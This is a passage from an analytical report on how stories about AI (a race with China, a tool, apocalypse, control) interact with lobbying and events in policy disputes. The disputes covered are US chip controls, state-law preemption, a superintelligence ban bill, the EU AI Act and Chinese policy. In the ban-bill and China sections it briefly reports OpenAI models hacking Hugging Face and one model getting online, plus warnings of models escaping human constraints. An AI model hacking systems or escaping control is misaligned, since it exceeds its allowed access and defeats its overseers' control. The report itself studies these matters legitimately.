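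They wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as cooking, cleaning, gardening and caring for older people, and about art, friendship, conservation and social justice. One social scientist pointed out that the same technology can detect movement in a drone's video and help to read hospital scans, so a story that calls it simply good or bad leaves something out. Chubb and colleagues argue that the missing stories would help people decide what they want from AI, not just whether to hope for it or fear it.

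Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews show what these academics believed about public stories, which may not match the stories people hear or tell. When Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for metaphors for AI a few years later, the answers were mostly mundane. Stories about justice were not entirely absent in 2020 either, since Schiff found ethics keywords in most earlier *New York Times* articles about AI. Ordinary stories may exist but get less attention than dramatic ones.

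It is also unclear how a legislator would use more varied stories. A story about a robot that helps an older person live at home suggests standards for medical devices, and perhaps public money for care, but it does not help a legislator decide whether a company should train a more powerful model. Such stories could therefore bring new proposals into the debate without making it easier to choose between a regulator and a pause.

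### What an AI company's staff expect

Anthropic's surveys show that people who reason in similar ways can still have very different expectations of AI. In August 2026, the company put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences in their answers about the future and about how much time AI saves.

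| Answer | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| A work task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than half |

Among both Anthropic staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. A nurse and an Anthropic engineer who both expected AI to do half of their work would tend to predict similar unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, rather than in how they think the labour market works.

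Anthropic's staff made the same connection as the public: those who expected more automation also expected more unemployment. They would have had no reason to do so if they had fully accepted Andreessen's argument that people will have work however good machines become. This is some evidence against the view that disagreements about AI come mainly from deep stories. However, the finding is only a correlation, and people who are gloomy or excited about AI in general may give high answers to both questions.

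The company also used people's answers to calculate how fast the American economy would grow in 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Even the lower figure is about twice the country's usual growth rate. These rates depend on Anthropic's economic model and are not participants' own forecasts. Differences in how much time people thought AI would save contributed most to the gap.

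Staff may expect more because they use AI more skilfully or because they know what the company is developing. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and employees benefit financially if the company's products succeed. The survey can't separate these explanations. The gap should narrow as other workers get similar tools if experience is the main cause, but it could last if Anthropic mostly attracts people who already hold such views.

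People with high expectations of AI can also favor different policies, as the disagreement between Andreessen and MIRI shows. Still, a legislator who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 has reason to consider proposals, such as a universal basic income or a limit on the speed of deployment, that would seem premature to a colleague who expects AI to do a quarter of that work. The two could share every assumption about markets and government and differ only in their forecasts.

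## Four policy disputes in which the narratives met interests and events

Surveys and experiments mostly measure support for a policy. To see whether stories affect its adoption, researchers have to follow real disputes, in which companies lobby, elections change who holds power and AI systems do things their makers didn't expect. Each of the four disputes here lasted for years, so researchers can check whether a proposal's standing changed when the story about AI changed or when something else did.

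### The race argument in Washington

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how American companies soon made use of the plan. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal at Facebook, he warned that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

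The government gradually adopted the argument. In 2021, a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. ChatGPT came out a month later, so it can't have started the policy, but it made the policy seem more important. Officials increasingly believed that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

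President Trump kept the narrative but changed the policy. On his first day in office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order because it had held American companies back. Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. Sacks thought winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad rather than withhold them. The government later let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions.

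So the same race argument accompanied opposite policies on chips, and companies' interests are a better guide to who took which side. Nvidia makes the chips and calls export controls "misguided". Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, doesn't sell chips, and wants the controls tightened. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large Pentagon contracts. Some of the companies' executives probably believed what they said. Neither administration proposed slowing American development. The race argument may have ruled out that option and left the choice among the others to lobbying, but a slowdown would also have cost the companies money, so their interests could explain its absence too.

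Opponents of safety rules also used the argument. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety helped draft it, according to Bareis and colleagues. A website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but his official message gave a different reason: the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them. That reasoning belongs to the tool narrative. The warnings about China may still have influenced him.

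### Attempts to override state laws

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The White House's July 2025 Action Plan discouraged states from regulating AI. White House allies in Congress had already tried to pass a law stopping states from doing so, and several more attempts followed.

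| Date | Attempt | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House votes for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans try to add similar language to a defence bill | Failed |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order sets up a Justice Department task force to sue states, and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws | No court ruling |
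| 20 March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | A sponsor is rewriting it to protect stricter state laws |

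The Senate vote was the argument's clearest defeat. Supporters of the ban had warned that without it the United States would lose to China. But 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed the ban, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise that she thought would leave children and musicians exposed. The 99 senators who voted against the ban may still have worried about China, but they also had to weigh stories about children and states' rights from state officials who stood to lose power.

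Republicans then tried other ways to preempt state AI laws. They made a second attempt in Congress that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), and Trump signed the executive order three weeks later. The order worried California officials most, because their state had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Yet six months after the order, states were passing more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois later became the first state to require yearly independent safety audits of the leading AI developers.

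Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024 and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, but Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement before any court ruled. The new law relies on telling people when a company uses AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said it dropped many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may have mattered, but legislators had already delayed the original law once, and Polis had voiced doubts about it when he signed it, so the race argument isn't needed to explain why he wanted a weaker law.

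Money doesn't explain the results very well either. Leading the Future, a campaign group, holds that regulation helps China and that one federal law should override state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists gifts of $25 million each from Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. By Gage's count, groups on this side spent $27.9 million on the 2026 midterms, while groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered. But Hashim also thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests, so the Democrats' victory doesn't show what voters thought of the argument about a race with China.

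That victory still changed what Congress was likely to pass. As of 29 November 2026, none of the main attempts to override state laws had become a federal statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January. In June, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted a three-year override of state laws, as the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows. Trahan now wants "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones standing. Any bill still needs Trump's signature, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect Democrats to divide over what to pass.

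Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says that events have "debunked" the argument about China, because California's law on advanced AI has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the top companies. But less than a year under one law is weak evidence, and a company is unlikely to leave California over that law because it can't leave its staff and investors behind. Trahan doesn't reject the goal of leading, and writes that state rules help build the public trust that "lasting leadership requires". Obernolte also said the FRONTIER Act would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By 2026, politicians were using the race to defend independent audits as well as to oppose them.

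### How much of the race is fiction?

Some critics think the race to AGI exists mostly in American rhetoric. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In its March 2026 five-year plan, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't concentrated the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story that China is racing to build superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

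These sources overlap, because the Transformer article is based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper. A government might also leave a secret programme out of its published plans. Rendall and colleagues allow for this, saying only that China does not obviously talk or behave "at any rate in public" as if it were racing to superintelligence.

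There is better evidence for a more ordinary rivalry. The State Council set a target of leading the world, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But Chinese companies spend far less. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time Transformer published its article, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

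The two countries clearly compete over chips, products and weapons, but there is much less evidence that Beijing is sprinting towards superintelligence. A person could accept both claims and still want safety rules. Abiri assumes there is a race and argues that if rivals catch up within months, a country that gives up its rules gets a brief lead in exchange for lasting danger. A supporter of the dominance doctrine would answer that a few months could be decisive once AI speeds up AI research. More documents from Beijing wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about how AI will develop.

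The story could also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying it already is. Transformer reports one anecdote that fits this warning. The White House released its Action Plan shortly before an AI conference opened in Shanghai, and at one meeting a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. If this happened often, a narrative in one country would be removing policy options in another, but a single remark can't show how often it happened.

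### From a pause letter to a ban

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, the same year.

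The institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The table shows how the demands grew.

| | Pause letter (2023) | Statement (2025) | Ban bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
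| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development |
| Until when | At least six months | Scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Never for superintelligence; for the rest, until a new agency has rules |
| Who would enforce it | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | Not stated | A federal department, with prison terms of up to 20 years |

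The bill's definition of superintelligence has problems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Researchers usually call a system that merely matches people AGI, not superintelligence. A November article in *Reason* magazine argued in its headline that the ban would "criminalize today's AI". The definition matters a great deal because the bill would shut down any company that broke the law.

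That month, Casar called for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). This would target the process that both MIRI and proponents of the dominance doctrine expect to produce superintelligence, and ordinary users would have less to fear from it than from a broader ban. It would still be hard to draft. AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building AI, as Rendall and colleagues note, so legislators would have to decide how much human involvement makes the work legal.

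The bill also borrows from the race argument. The Biden administration used export controls so that America could reach superintelligence first, and the bill would make them part of an American effort to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

The story changed very little between 2023 and 2026. The question in the 2023 letter was whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, and Sanders later asked in an interview with the Associated Press whether anyone wanted a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". The story alone therefore can't explain why nobody introduced such a bill until 2026.

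The evidence changed much more. In 2023 the letter's supporters had to ask people to imagine an AI getting out of control, but by September 2026 they could point to the OpenAI models that had hacked Hugging Face in July. The incident of 20 September, when an OpenAI model got online, came too late to prompt the bill. A photograph in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows that Sanders had already spoken at a Washington conference on AI legislation five days earlier. Some of the industry had also changed its position. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that staff at leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Company heads Altman, Amodei and Musk did not go as far, but all three had called for more government oversight, which Trump resisted.

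However, people still had to interpret the evidence. After the same summer of incidents, Nadella proposed that companies limit what their models could access, and Sanders proposed prison sentences for people who developed superintelligence. The incidents probably made some response more urgent, but each man's existing view of companies and technology helped determine what he proposed.

Support for a ban may also have grown for reasons unrelated to extinction. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a growing backlash against AI among people who agree on little else. Someone who has lost work to AI or objects to a nearby data centre can support a ban without expecting the end of the world. Counting every supporter of the bill as a believer in the apocalypse narrative would therefore overestimate that narrative's influence.

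By December the bill had attracted attention but had not been adopted, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. A milder form of its central idea has fared better. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government order a company to correct or pause a model if the company failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. In June, a safety group had complained that the earlier draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan attributes the changes to months of feedback and to new risks, including recursive self-improvement. She also says that safety and transparency requirements once seemed "the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress". The election had made a pause more realistic without requiring a new narrative about AI. The ban bill might also have helped by making a limited power to pause look moderate, but nobody has tested that.

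### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A company selling software that screens job applicants, for example, would have to assess the software's risks, keep records and put a CE mark on the product, as manufacturers do with toys and lifts. A few uses, such as social scoring by governments, would be illegal. The proposal applied the tool narrative, because it treated the danger as dependent on the use and placed duties mainly on the company that put the product on the market.

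A general-purpose model doesn't fit that design, because it has no single intended purpose. If a small firm built a hiring tool on another company's language model, the firm would have to answer for a model it couldn't inspect. Member states were already discussing this problem in late 2021, and the Future of Life Institute was among the groups asking for the law to cover general-purpose systems. OpenAI argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to a document that *Time* magazine later published. In December 2022, national ministers agreed that some high-risk rules should extend to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, but the ministers were working from drafts developed over about a year, so the chatbot can't have prompted the first step toward covering these systems.

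The call for a pause did make the subject urgent for the European Parliament. In April 2023, a dozen members working on the Act published a letter in response. They disagreed with some of the call's more alarmist statements but shared its concern about very powerful AI, and they promised rules for it instead of a pause. Their letter is unusually direct evidence that an apocalypse text reached the people writing a law. In June, Parliament voted for duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models that others build on.

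France, Germany and Italy pushed back in November 2023. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave foundation models to codes of conduct, and they warned that binding rules would hurt European innovation. This position was consistent with the original tool narrative, but it also suited two start-ups that hoped to compete with American laboratories, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. A former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising Mistral. The narrative and the lobbying could each explain the governments' position, and the timing doesn't help distinguish their effects.

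Negotiators reached a compromise that December. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, among other duties. The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The preamble puts apocalypse and present-harm concerns in the same paragraph, where its examples of systemic risk include loss of control, models that copy themselves, help with chemical or biological weapons, and harmful bias.

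Some rules for general-purpose models would probably have been added without any talk of extinction, because small firms needed information from the companies whose models they used. The extra tier for the most powerful models is harder to explain that way, since a hiring tool can discriminate regardless of how much computing its model required. The warnings of 2023 seem to have contributed to that tier, along with rapid progress in AI and the United States' choice of a similar threshold that October. Bareis and colleagues say that the catastrophic narrative created political "lock-in effects", and they note that Bengio later chaired one of the working groups on the code of practice for general-purpose models. His appointment gave someone who held that narrative a part in applying the law, but it doesn't show that the narrative produced the law, which had been in force since August 2024.

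The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the older product-safety rules faced possible delay. That July, more than 40 heads of European companies asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. Officially, this was partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. European leaders had also become more worried about falling behind America and China, and the Trump administration was objecting to EU technology rules.

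The proposal put off protections against present harms, such as biased hiring software, after the duties on systemic risk had already taken effect. The executives who asked for the delay complained about costs and unclear rules, and late standards would have held up the hiring rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The delay is therefore weak evidence that concern about extinction crowds out other concerns, though critics who hold that view could cite it.

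### China: control and survival

Chinese officials have used the language of control since the start of the country's AI strategy. They promised "safe, reliable and controllable" development in the 2017 plan and included "safe and controllable" in official ethical principles in 2019. The phrase is broader than it sounds in English because *anquan*, the word for safety, also means security. Earlier cybersecurity policy used the same phrase for technology that foreign suppliers couldn't disrupt. Rules from 2023 also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". "Controllable" can therefore mean that engineers can stop a system, that the Communist Party can control its output, or that Americans can't cut off the supply.

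This language accompanied rapid adoption of AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that Beijing thought about AI "in a very instrumental way", asking what it could do for the country's economic, political and social goals. This view combines a control narrative with a tool narrative and leaves little room for a pause.

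The tone became more urgent in November 2026. On 3 November, the same planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as 凤凰网 reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The government's legislative plans had included a general AI law in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025, so the announcement revived that option. Then *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

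The theme wasn't completely new. In a September 2024 safety framework, a national standards committee had listed the risk that AI might seek power and compete with humans for control. Such a warning took two more years to appear in the party's leading journal. The essay joined the control and apocalypse narratives, since the fear that AI will escape turns "controllable" from a slogan into an urgent demand.

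It also makes part of the case against the race out of date. Transformer reported earlier that year that Chinese policymakers treated AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which people don't fear losing control of. By November, at least one official journal was taking runaway AI seriously. This doesn't mean that China is racing to build it. Andreessen and MIRI drew opposite conclusions from similar expectations, which suggests that a government that fears an intelligence explosion might try to be first or might want everyone to stop.

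Several other things could explain the change. Models had become more capable, and the summer's incidents had happened at an American company, which made them easy to discuss in a Chinese journal. Diplomacy could also explain it, because the essay is about global governance and its warning supports China's wish for a larger role in setting international rules. China also has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a worldwide limit on the most powerful systems would set it back less. The warning could still be sincere, since a government can fear a technology and also gain from restricting it.

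Outsiders can seldom test these explanations. In Idaho, a researcher could read how a bill's sponsor changed his argument during debate, but Chinese officials publish only the outcome of their discussions, so scholars have to infer much from small changes in wording. An essay in *Qiushi* shows what officials may now say in public, but it is weaker evidence about the law they will write.

### Histories and experiments

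Only a history could have shown that the race argument survived a change of president while chip policy reversed. An experiment can measure how a passage about China affects readers soon after they read it, but it can't reproduce two administrations or eight years of a company's lobbying. Histories also cover whether policies were adopted, and their dates can rule out a supposed cause. For example, ChatGPT can't have prompted the chip controls that came before it.

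But dates can't establish a cause. European negotiators might have agreed on a systemic-risk tier even if nobody had published the pause letter, and there is no comparable case without the letter to check against. Four disputes are also too few to average out the effects of lobbying, elections and incidents, and these four are well known partly because people told dramatic stories about them. A fair sample would include dull disputes, such as those over procurement rules or technical standards, in which officials may have settled a lot with hardly any story.

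Random assignment supplies the missing comparison, as it did when Battiston and colleagues tested a politician's speeches. But their participants had nothing to gain or lose from their answers, unlike the companies and officials in these disputes.

Comparing American states could provide some of the benefits of both. Many states consider similar AI bills at different times, and campaign groups advertise in some states and not in others. A researcher could record when warnings about China reached each legislature, then compare how amendments and votes changed afterward with how they changed over the same period in states the warnings hadn't reached. Lobbyists choose their targets, so the evidence would still be weaker than evidence from random assignment. A campaign group could fix that by picking the states by lottery, and it would also learn whether its advertisements worked.
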